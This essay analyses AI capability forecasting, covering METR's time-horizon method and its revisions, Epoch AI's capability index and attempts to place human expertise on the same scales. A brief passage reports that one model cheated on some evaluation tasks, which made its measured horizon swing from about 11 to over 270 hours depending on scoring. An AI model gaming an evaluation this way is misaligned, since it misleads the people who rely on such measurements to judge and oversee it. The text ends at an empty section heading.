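Most benchmarks saturate before they have a long series of record scores. METR tries to avoid this with its time horizon, which ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Working time has no upper limit, so one scale could in principle cover every model from 2019 onwards. But METR needs tasks hard enough for the best models, and by spring 2026 it had almost run out of them.

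### From timed tasks to a time horizon

The method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times (for two times, the square root of their product).
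2. Each model attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

If $h$ is a model's 50% horizon and $t$ is the length of a task, the chance of success is

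$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model gets these results:

| Time people need | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's success rate | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Odds of success | 16 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 4 |

The odds of success fall by a factor of four each time the task gets four times longer, so $\beta$ is 1. The 50% horizon is 4 hours and the 80% horizon is 1 hour. In general, the 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon, so it is much shorter than $h$ when the curve is flat (small $\beta$). In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes, which gives a $\beta$ of about 0.6.

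A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a 4-hour horizon doesn't imply a 50% chance on every 4-hour task. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

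### The 2025 trend and its revision

METR published its first trend in March 2025. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of just under an hour. The best horizon had doubled about every seven months.

In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

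| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time for the whole period barely changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023, but the recent trend became much steeper. A doubling time of 131 days means a sevenfold increase each year, and one of 89 days means a 17-fold increase.

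The models were the same, but changing the tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A forecaster should therefore treat the gap between 131 and 165 days as uncertainty about the trend, not as evidence that AI progress sped up in January.

METR also measured human times for a smaller share of the long tasks in the new set, 5 of 31 compared with 6 of 14 in the old one. The other 26 lengths are estimates. If those estimates are too high, they inflate the horizons of recent models but hardly affect those of older ones, so growth looks too fast. At one doubling every 89 days, the horizon doubles about eight times in two years. If one of those doublings came entirely from overestimated task lengths, the true doubling time would be about 101 days,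 and most of the growth would remain.

### How the suite ran out of long tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Once models could do most of these, high estimates became much less certain. The table uses METR's January figures, except for Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

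| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6 is so high because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. To find where a strong model's success rate drops to 50%, METR has to extend the curve past most of the data. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 16 hours, and a model solves 90% of the 4-hour tasks. Drawing the curve through its results at 4 and 16 hours and extending it to 50% gives these horizons:

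| Successes in 10 attempts at 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 6 | 22 hours |
| 7 | 38 hours |
| 8 | 171 hours |

Six successes instead of seven would lower the estimate by 16 hours, while eight would raise it by 133. With more successes the curve is flatter, so it falls to 50% at a much longer task length. Results on 64-hour and 256-hour tasks would prevent this by showing directly whether the model still succeeds half the time. METR's fit uses all the tasks, which makes it more stable than this example, but it has the same asymmetry.

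A few tasks could strongly affect the results even before the best models reached the end of the suite. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* complained that only 14 tasks fell in the length range that was then decisive, and that most were security puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train on anyway. The post argues that progress on these tasks may not carry over to others, a problem that more long tasks of the same kinds wouldn't solve. It doesn't accuse the companies of aiming at METR's chart.

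On May 8, 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and a notice that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". In June, METR (2026) could no longer give a robust estimate at all. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks, and its horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
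|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | |

The highest of these limits, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September on five difficult tasks, including a version of a popular contest in AI research.

METR published its next trend on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

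That rate is about a tenfold increase per year. An earlier forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, interpreted the January revision as showing the same growth and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. The November figures show no slowdown yet. At this rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a working month of 167 hours in a little over seven months. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release, that would be around spring 2027. METR's original trend would have reached a working month in 2030.

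The new suite fills the gap in long tasks, but Faisal reports that its human times are mostly estimates. The longest part of the scale therefore now depends mainly on people's judgment of how long the work would take.

### How far noise and modelling choices move the estimates

In March 2026 METR published an analysis of its own method, which found that human times are very noisy. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates made without a timed attempt fell within a factor of four. Averaging several people's times reduces the error. Under the same noise model, if four people finish a task, their average is within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80% of the time.

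Besides widening the intervals, this noise probably inflates the strongest models' horizons. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be there partly because someone overestimated them, just as the top score on a leaderboard is probably partly due to luck. Models that complete these tasks then get credit for longer work than they did. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to no noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, though the true correction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

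The shape of the fitted curve also matters, and it can make better results lower a model's 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task. Models do occasionally fail such tasks, and these failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

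| Change to the method | Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Use the same steepness for all models | About 8.4 hours |
| Correct for noise in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Use only tasks that are not public | 7.2 hours |
| Use only non-public tasks and correct for noise | 5.3 hours |

Using the same steepness for all models is the strongest candidate to replace the standard method, because it predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any alternative METR tried. The drop on non-public tasks is harder to interpret. It came almost entirely from five public RE-Bench research tasks, on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

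All the changes in the table lower the estimate, so 12 hours was probably too high. But other changes would raise it. For example, METR ignores people who fail a task. Suppose two people finish in 2 and 8 hours, and two others give up after 6. METR would record the geometric mean of the two finishing times, 4 hours, although three of the four people worked for at least 6 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis, found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR also notes that using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would make its task lengths about 25% longer.

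Most of these problems have little effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all horizons equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the date of a given milestone shifts by one doubling time, about four months at the recent rate. An error that grows with task length could change the slope, but this hasn't been tested. For instance, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, who finish faster. ErnestScribbler has asked for the data to check this.

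Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models, then compared it with human time. The two rose together over most of the range, but difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

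This makes the horizons of GPT-4 and its contemporaries hard to take literally, but it does little to undermine METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian plotted a measure of ability that doesn't use human working time, and a simple rescaling of it reproduced METR's published horizons almost exactly. The chart is therefore a good record of growing ability on these tasks. A forecast of month-long horizons is less secure, because nobody knows how difficulty changes with task length beyond a day or so. If there is another range where difficulty barely rises with length, a small improvement in the models could increase horizons sharply.

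### A fixed success rate or people's own

METR's horizon uses a 50% success rate for tasks of every length. People succeed at different rates on tasks of different lengths and often fail long ones, so some critics would instead compare a model with people's success rate on each task. The table applies both approaches to the model from the first example, with invented figures for two groups of people.

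| Time people need | Model | Contractors | People with a strong reason to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 90% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 70% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 15% | 65% |

At a fixed success rate of 50%, the model has a 4-hour horizon. Measured against the contractors, its horizon is infinite, because it does better than they do at every task length. The second measure has some appeal, since a system better than people at everything shouldn't get a finite horizon merely because everyone fails certain long tasks. METR accepts that there is a good argument for general human-level AI having an infinite horizon.

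But the same model does worse than the motivated group everywhere. The comparison depends on how hard the people in it tried, and there are reasons to doubt that they tried hard on long tasks. METR paid extra for speed or success, but a contractor who abandons a difficult job loses a bonus, while an employee who does so may lose a client or a promotion. The contractors also did not know the project, and in the original study they had an eight-hour limit that the models did not. METR says it left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

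That is a sensible reason to distrust the contractors' failure rate, but it also applies to METR's own measure. If people easily give up on long tasks, the recorded times come from the fastest or most persistent people.

The fixed success rate is better for tracking growth because it stays the same when the human sample changes. It also matches what a user wants to know, whether the work will get done. But a 50% horizon of one week can't show whether a model is better or worse than an employee at week-long tasks. That comparison requires measuring both the success rate and the speed of people who have enough time and proper incentives. Until METR has such data for long tasks, the time horizon gives little support to claims that models have passed people on them or still fall short.

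### Horizons for other kinds of work

METR's tasks are mostly well-defined software problems that a program can mark. Outside software, METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. The test conditions matter as much as the subject. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that the model's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes when it can't write out its reasoning. That estimate comes from a different suite, which the model has also nearly saturated.

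The November update includes some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The best results on evaluation design still improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. There are too few such tasks to fit a trend.

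The sharpest criticism is that horizons on real work are far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart using ECI scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal gives those figures as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

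Part of this gap may come from tasks that nobody could do. If 15% of real tasks are impossible, a model has to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. For the model in the first example, that reduces the 80% horizon from 1 hour to 15 minutes. With Claude Opus 4.6's flatter curve, the horizon would shrink by a factor of ten. Errors in the extrapolation add to the gap, because METR had no reliable measurements for these models on its old suite.

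These effects could explain much of the difference, but probably not all of it. METR says that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. A company planning to delegate work should use horizons from its own tasks. Naam's evidence that the gap is widening matters more to forecasters, because it implies that horizons are growing more slowly on real work. But the evidence so far covers only a few months of 2026, too short a period to establish a separate trend.

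### Should every benchmark publish time and pay?

One proposal is that every benchmark's developers should publish the skill level, time per question and pay of the people in its human baseline. Forecasters could then place all benchmarks on one scale of human working time. Where developers already test people, this would take almost no extra work, because the software can record the times.

Reporting people's working time, pay and skill would be useful even without a common scale. Time and pay help a reader judge how hard people tried. Skill matters because a virologist may need ten minutes for a question that a programmer could not answer in a month, so "a ten-minute question" means little unless the reader knows who answered it.

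Converting scores into horizons is much more difficult. A benchmark needs both short and long tasks to show how success falls with length. Suppose every question on a test takes people half an hour, and a model scores 95%. Its horizon would be 9.5 hours with a $\beta$ of 1, but 68 hours with a $\beta$ of 0.6, and the results could not show which is right. Many question-and-answer benchmarks probably have this problem.

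Human time also has to predict what is hard for AI, and it doesn't always. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding and a later study of a broad range of office work, which both found it a poor predictor. OpenAI also found no correlation between a job's price and models' success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, although more expensive jobs should generally take longer.

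Benchmark developers who can't afford to time people can guess the times instead, but the resulting horizons may not be comparable with METR's. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used language models' guesses of how long a typical AI researcher would need for each task. This gave GPT-4's June 2023 version a horizon of 24 minutes, with an interval of 4 to 51 minutes. METR's estimates for two other versions of GPT-4 are under 4 minutes. The difference could come from the tasks, the guessed times or both.

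The disclosure is worth requiring, but scores should be converted to a common time scale only where difficulty clearly rises with human time. Nguyen and Fithian's check is a reasonable way to test this. It estimates each question's difficulty from the models' results and plots it against human time. Developers should also mark whether they measured or guessed the time for each question, so that a forecaster can see how much of a trend depends on the guesses.

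## Putting many benchmarks and people on one scale

METR ranks tasks by how long they take people. Forecasters can also compare models from different years using only benchmark scores, by linking tests that some of the same models took. A forecast spanning several years needs a method like these because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, though some saturate faster. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. The two models came out less than seven months apart. A forecaster who used only that tier would have little history to extrapolate from, and scores would have little room left to rise.

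### How overlapping scores fix the scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI. It uses the logistic curve given earlier, in which the expected score depends on the model's capability, $C$, and the benchmark's difficulty, $D$, and slope, $\alpha$:

$$s = \sigma\big(\alpha(C-D)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 145, the formula gives these predictions:

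| Capability | $\alpha(C-D)$ | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 150 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 165 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 180 | 3.5 | 97% |

Going from 150 to 165 adds 26 points to the score, but another 15 points of capability add only 9.

Nobody observes capability or difficulty directly, so the method infers both from the scores. Suppose an old model scores 27% and a newer model scores 73% on an easy test with a slope of 0.1. These scores correspond to $\alpha(C-D)$ values of −1 and +1, so the newer model is 20 points more capable. If the newer model scores 27% on a harder test with the same slope, and the newest model scores 73%, the newest model is another 20 points ahead. It is therefore 40 points above the old model, although those two never took the same test. The newer model's two scores also show that the second test is 20 points harder than the first.

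In practice the slopes are unknown too. Each new benchmark then adds two unknowns, so at least two models with known capabilities have to be tested on it, and more for a reliable result. Models tested on more than one benchmark link them. For example, GPT-4 scored 92% on the school problems of GSM8K and 1% on the competition problems of OTIS Mock AIME, so it connects LLaMA-7B, which scored 11% on GSM8K, with GPT-5, which scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME. This link is weak on its own because both of GPT-4's scores are near the ends of the range.

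Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with fewer than four results, as Epoch AI does for the ECI. A program then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values.

Benchmark scores determine only relative positions on the scale. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes, so researchers have to fix two values by convention. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. On the original scale they scored 1.81 and 2.65, so one original unit is worth about 24 ECI points. The zero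 is arbitrary, so a score of 150 is not "15% better" than one of 130.

Each new result can slightly change old values because Epoch AI estimates them all together. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECI of 150.0 in the data of September 1, 2026, but a later page, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, gives 152. At the recent rate, two points equal nearly two months of progress. A forecaster should take the whole series from one day's data rather than add new scores to an old download.

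The index also helps forecast scores on a single benchmark that has too few records for its own curve. Suppose the best model has an ECI of 155, and a new benchmark has a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1. The predicted score today is 18%. If the best ECI rises by 14 points a year, the predicted score is 48% after one year and 79% after two. These predictions may be too low, because Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Most scores on those benchmarks are still close to zero, where the curve is almost flat.

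### How much one number captures

The method works only if models that do well on one benchmark generally do well on others. Epoch AI checked this with rank correlations, which are 1 if models rank in the same order on two benchmarks and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

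These figures probably overstate the agreement. Some pairs may have had only five models in common, in which case two unrelated benchmarks would reach a correlation of 0.7 by luck about 12% of the time. A wide range of release dates also raises the correlation, since a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test. Benchmarks are likely to agree less about models from the same few months, and that agreement is more useful to a forecaster.

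The ECI's median correlation with its component benchmarks is 0.90, and the lowest is 0.46. These correlations are partly circular because Epoch AI calculates the index from the same benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the fit by Ho and colleagues accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores.

Some of the remaining variation is systematic. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second dimension in the scores. Burnham called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

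The model with the highest overall score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't necessarily lead in every field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI also calculates the index for single fields, on the same scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone who used the overall index in September to forecast the automation of programming would have picked the wrong leader.

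### How fast the best score is rising

Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about 13 ECI points a year, or roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of METR's time horizon.

They also looked for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines that meet at a date the program chose. The lines met in April 2024, and the rate rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69, a ratio of 1.95. This was weak evidence on its own, because the ratio fell just short of the threshold of two they used for a detection. When they ran the method on artificial data with no acceleration, they still detected one in 38% of cases on average.

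A related analysis by Epoch AI estimated that progress sped up from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 after, but its data went back to December 2021, and estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. The evidence is better now because there are more records. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year and is based on 13 records, while its line for other models rises by 6 points a year and is based on ten. An earlier comparison by Epoch AI found that reasoning models also brought a one-off jump in performance.

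The line for reasoning models has passed a small test. Based on data through September 1, it predicted a best score of 165.3 for September 3, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that day, scored 166. The best score has since reached 173, while the line predicts 168.8 for early December, with a range of 165.2 to 175.0. The latest record is high but within the range, so it doesn't show another acceleration, particularly since revisions have raised some older scores by a point or two.

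A more basic objection is that the measured speed of progress depends on the formula. A logistic curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%, and it does so on every benchmark. If benchmarks differ in the shape of their curves, the scores still show which model is better but not by how much, and a claim that progress is accelerating depends on the size of those differences. Developers also keep replacing old benchmarks with ones that separate current models, so the measure changes along with the models.

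METR's time horizon accelerated in the same year, which makes it less likely that the acceleration is purely an artefact of the formula. But this isn't fully independent evidence, because METR's tasks are mostly software work, which is also well represented in the ECI. Progress in programming and mathematics probably sped up considerably, though the evidence doesn't establish that it exactly doubled.

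### Where people break the single scale

Adding people to the index would let forecasters compare its abstract scores with human performance. They could then ask when AI will pass the average adult or the expert, without choosing a single benchmark. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tried this by entering groups of people in the data as if they were AI models.

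With all the benchmarks included, the average person came out as more capable than the experts. This was because researchers had mostly given ordinary people tests of common sense, which counted as difficult because they were hard for AI. Graduates had mostly taken hard science tests and got lower scores.

More data would solve part of this problem. When the lab filled some gaps with guesses, giving educated groups 100% wherever average people scored over 90%, most expert groups moved back above the average person. But a single scale can't show that people and AI are good at different things. Science graduates scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC puzzle tests, while people with doctorates in other fields scored 22% on GPQA Diamond. In spring 2026 the best models scored about 95% on GPQA Diamond and under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The formula gives whoever is more capable the higher expected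 score on every benchmark, so it can't put people ahead on puzzles and models ahead on science.

The lab's first solution was to remove eight of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI. This restored the expected order:

| Group | Capability (original scale) | Date when AI reached it, by the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled Generalist (educated, but in another field) | 1.54 | February 2024 |
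| Domain Expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

The removed tests were the ones on which people did best compared with AI, so these dates apply only to technical and scientific questions. The projection for Top Performers also relied on just two results, both 90%. One came from the best GeoBench player, and the other from a student with three International Mathematical Olympiad gold medals who took the hardest part of the MATH benchmark. The stated range of May 2027 to March 2028 doesn't include the uncertainty about where these people belong on the scale.

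### Four skills instead of one

In September 2026 the lab published a new version with four skill axes, which kept the tests that people find easy. Each test-taker $m$ has four abilities, $\theta_{m1}$ to $\theta_{m4}$. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $d_b$, a guessing floor $g_b$ and four weights, $a_{b1}$ to $a_{b4}$, for how much it depends on each skill. The expected score is

$$g_b + (1-g_b)\,\sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\theta_{mk} - d_b\right)$$

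This allows the reversal that one axis rules out. Take a puzzle test that depends only on the first skill and a four-option science test that depends only on the second, both with a weight of 2 and a difficulty of 0:

| Test-taker | First skill | Second skill | Puzzle test | Science test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate from another field | 1 | −1 | 88% | 34% |
| AI model | −1 | 1 | 12% | 91% |

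Because the formula adds the skills, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This assumption is doubtful for long practical tasks, where an agent that can't read the screen gains little from being a better programmer. The lab tried a version in which a test-taker needs every skill at once, but the program could not find a stable solution. A mixed version worked only with heavy restrictions and predicted scores less well.

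The lab named each axis after looking at the benchmarks that depend most purely on it:

- Fluid Intelligence: ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, a test of intuitive physics in pictures.
- Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning: the chemistry and biology parts of WMDP (a test of hazardous knowledge), GPQA's science subsets and FrontierMath.
- Agentic Capabilities: long practical tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index.
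- Legacy QA: older question-answering tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ.

The lab included nine groups of people as test-takers: average humans, skilled generalists, domain experts, a committee of each of these three, top performers, high-school qualifiers, and high-school top performers. It collected 52 scores for them from other studies. The number of scores per group ranges from 13 for domain experts to one each for the committee of skilled generalists and the high-school qualifiers.

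### The ordering assumptions

Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, compared with about a fifth in the original study. The program has to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from about six results on average. Many combinations of abilities and weights fit such data equally well, and without further assumptions, repeated runs converged on two different sets of axes.

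The lab therefore added two assumptions. The first is a strict ordering of people, in which a domain expert must be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every skill, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. The high-school groups rank below domain experts and top performers respectively. The ordering doesn't determine the size of any gap or whether a top performer beats a committee of experts.

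The second assumption is that each release in a family of AI models, such as Claude Opus, will probably improve on the one before, and by more if more time has passed between them. This assumption is weak enough for the data to override. The runs still produced different axes with only the assumption about the ordering of people, but all ten produced the same four axes when the second was added.

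To test each version, the lab measured the log of the probability it gave to scores left out of the fit. The final version beat the single axis by about 1,000 points, with a standard error of 33, which is strong evidence that benchmark scores depend on more than one skill. It also beat the four-axis version without assumptions by 107 points, with a standard error of 18. The version that assumed only the ordering of people was 109 points behind the final one, so it did no better than the version without assumptions. The assumptions therefore improved accuracy only when they included the one about AI models. The ordering of people may well be right, but this test provides no evidence for it.

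### The projected crossing dates

To project dates, the lab took many plausible sets of abilities from the fit. In each set it found the record-setting models on an axis, measured their rate of progress over a year and a half, and extended the line until it reached each human tier. The results are a range of dates for each crossing. Six of the ten runs gave the main forecast, and the other four placed people differently:

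| Axis | Best AI at the end of August 2026 | Projected crossings | In the other four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | Above average humans, near skilled generalists | Domain experts in spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 | AI still below average humans |
| Agentic Capabilities | Reaching skilled generalists | Committee of domain experts by mid-2027 | AI about to pass every tier |
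| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Above every tier (probability 85% to 95%) | Already passed | Almost no change in the human tiers |

The lab made no forecast for Legacy QA. People lead on that axis, but nobody has run its eight purest benchmarks on models released after mid-2024, and most of the older models already scored around 90%.

The dates in the table are central estimates. In the six main runs, the 95% ranges extend years past these dates, but all end by 2035. The runs also disagree with each other, which adds to the uncertainty. In the other four runs, the human tiers were on average 2.71 units lower on the agentic axis and 0.71 higher on the fluid axis than in the main six. For comparison, the lab normally included an AI model in the forecast only if its ability had a standard deviation below 0.33.

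Both groups of runs fit the observed scores equally well, so the data don't show which group is right. Six of the ten runs reaching one solution doesn't make that solution 60% likely, because where a run ends up depends partly on where it starts. A forecaster who uses this work should report both sets of dates.

### Later results

The fit ends in August, so it leaves out GPT-6 Astra and everything released since. The record on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness rose from 30% in July to 81% by December, which is probably above the average person's score. On *Humanity's First Exam*, which also has questions that need no special knowledge, the best models beat the human participants on single attempts. Both results support the six main runs, which put AI above the average person on fluid intelligence, although newer models could have overtaken people since August. If anything, the results suggest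 the spring 2027 date for domain experts is too late, but this is hard to confirm because nobody has published expert scores on either test.

However, when Hong (2026) tried the two models with the highest ECI scores on Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, both fell short of the standard for an employee. Epoch AI's staff are specialists in this work, so the result doesn't contradict the claim that AI has reached the level of skilled generalists on agentic benchmarks. But it counts against the four runs in which AI was about to pass every tier. It also makes mid-2027 look early for AI to reach the level of a committee of experts, if the forecast is meant to cover real jobs.

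### How much depends on the assumptions

One objection is that with so few human scores, the assumptions decide where people end up, and the list of scores supports this. None of the domain experts or top performers took any of the three benchmarks that define Fluid Intelligence, so their position on that axis comes from the ordering assumption and from indirect evidence on other tests. The ordering assumption is that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists, but it sets no upper limit on how good they are. Graduates already score 98% on ARC-AGI-1, so testing experts on it couldn't show how much better they are.

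The agentic axis has the same problem. No human group has a score on the three benchmarks that define it. The closest direct evidence is a single score of 72% for skilled generalists on OSWorld, which tests computer use. The committee of domain experts has three scores, but none measures a committee working through a long practical task. Two, for finance and law, are rates of agreement between experts rather than test scores. The third is the 35% of FrontierMath contest problems that at least one of eight teams solved.

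Assigning each score to a tier also takes judgment. Between the two versions, the lab moved the Olympiad medallist from Top Performer to Domain Expert, and the graduates' 98% on ARC-AGI-1 from a committee to individuals. Each change can be defended, but when a group has only one or two scores, as top performers do, such a choice could shift a crossing date considerably.

Even on the science axis, where the runs agree, the fit oddly places every model since 2023 above the human tiers. On GPQA Diamond, which belongs to this axis, GPT-4 scored 31% in 2023, while experts scored 70% to 81%, depending on the study. The contradiction may arise because the formula can attribute part of the experts' success to other skills. The conclusion that current models are ahead is much safer because it also holds for the raw scores. The best model scores 95% on GPQA Diamond, and on WMDP's chemistry questions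 the best model scores 81% and experts score 43%. The lab says that this axis rewards breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

The lab concedes most of this. It says that it had to add assumptions because the data were sparse, and that better human baselines would do the most to narrow the range of dates, especially for agentic work. But it points out that the four differing runs found the same axes and gave the same results for the best AI models. It also found that its intervals are wider than the data require, so the fit is cautious.

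Those replies are convincing for the AI models, which supply nearly all of the data, but they don't help much with people. The check on the intervals compares predicted benchmark scores with actual ones, so it can't show that the experts are placed correctly on an axis where nobody tested them.

A reader of the first version raised a different objection, that average people and experts are still employable, so AI can't have passed them in any ordinary sense. The lab replied that its tiers describe accuracy on well-defined benchmark tasks, and that a model in the expert tier can't necessarily replace an expert at work. This is a fair answer, but it means the crossing dates only predict when AI will match the scores that certain people would get on certain tests, including some tests those people never took.

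The four-axis fit is therefore good evidence that AI's lead over people depends on the skill, but weak evidence for any particular date. The lab plans to test the AI trends by fitting older data and comparing the resulting forecasts with later releases. Testing the human side requires new data. If the same skilled generalists and experts took ARC-AGI-2, GPQA and a set of practical tasks, the ordering of people would be measured, and the two groups of runs could no longer both fit the scores.

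## How forecasts of benchmark scores have turned out

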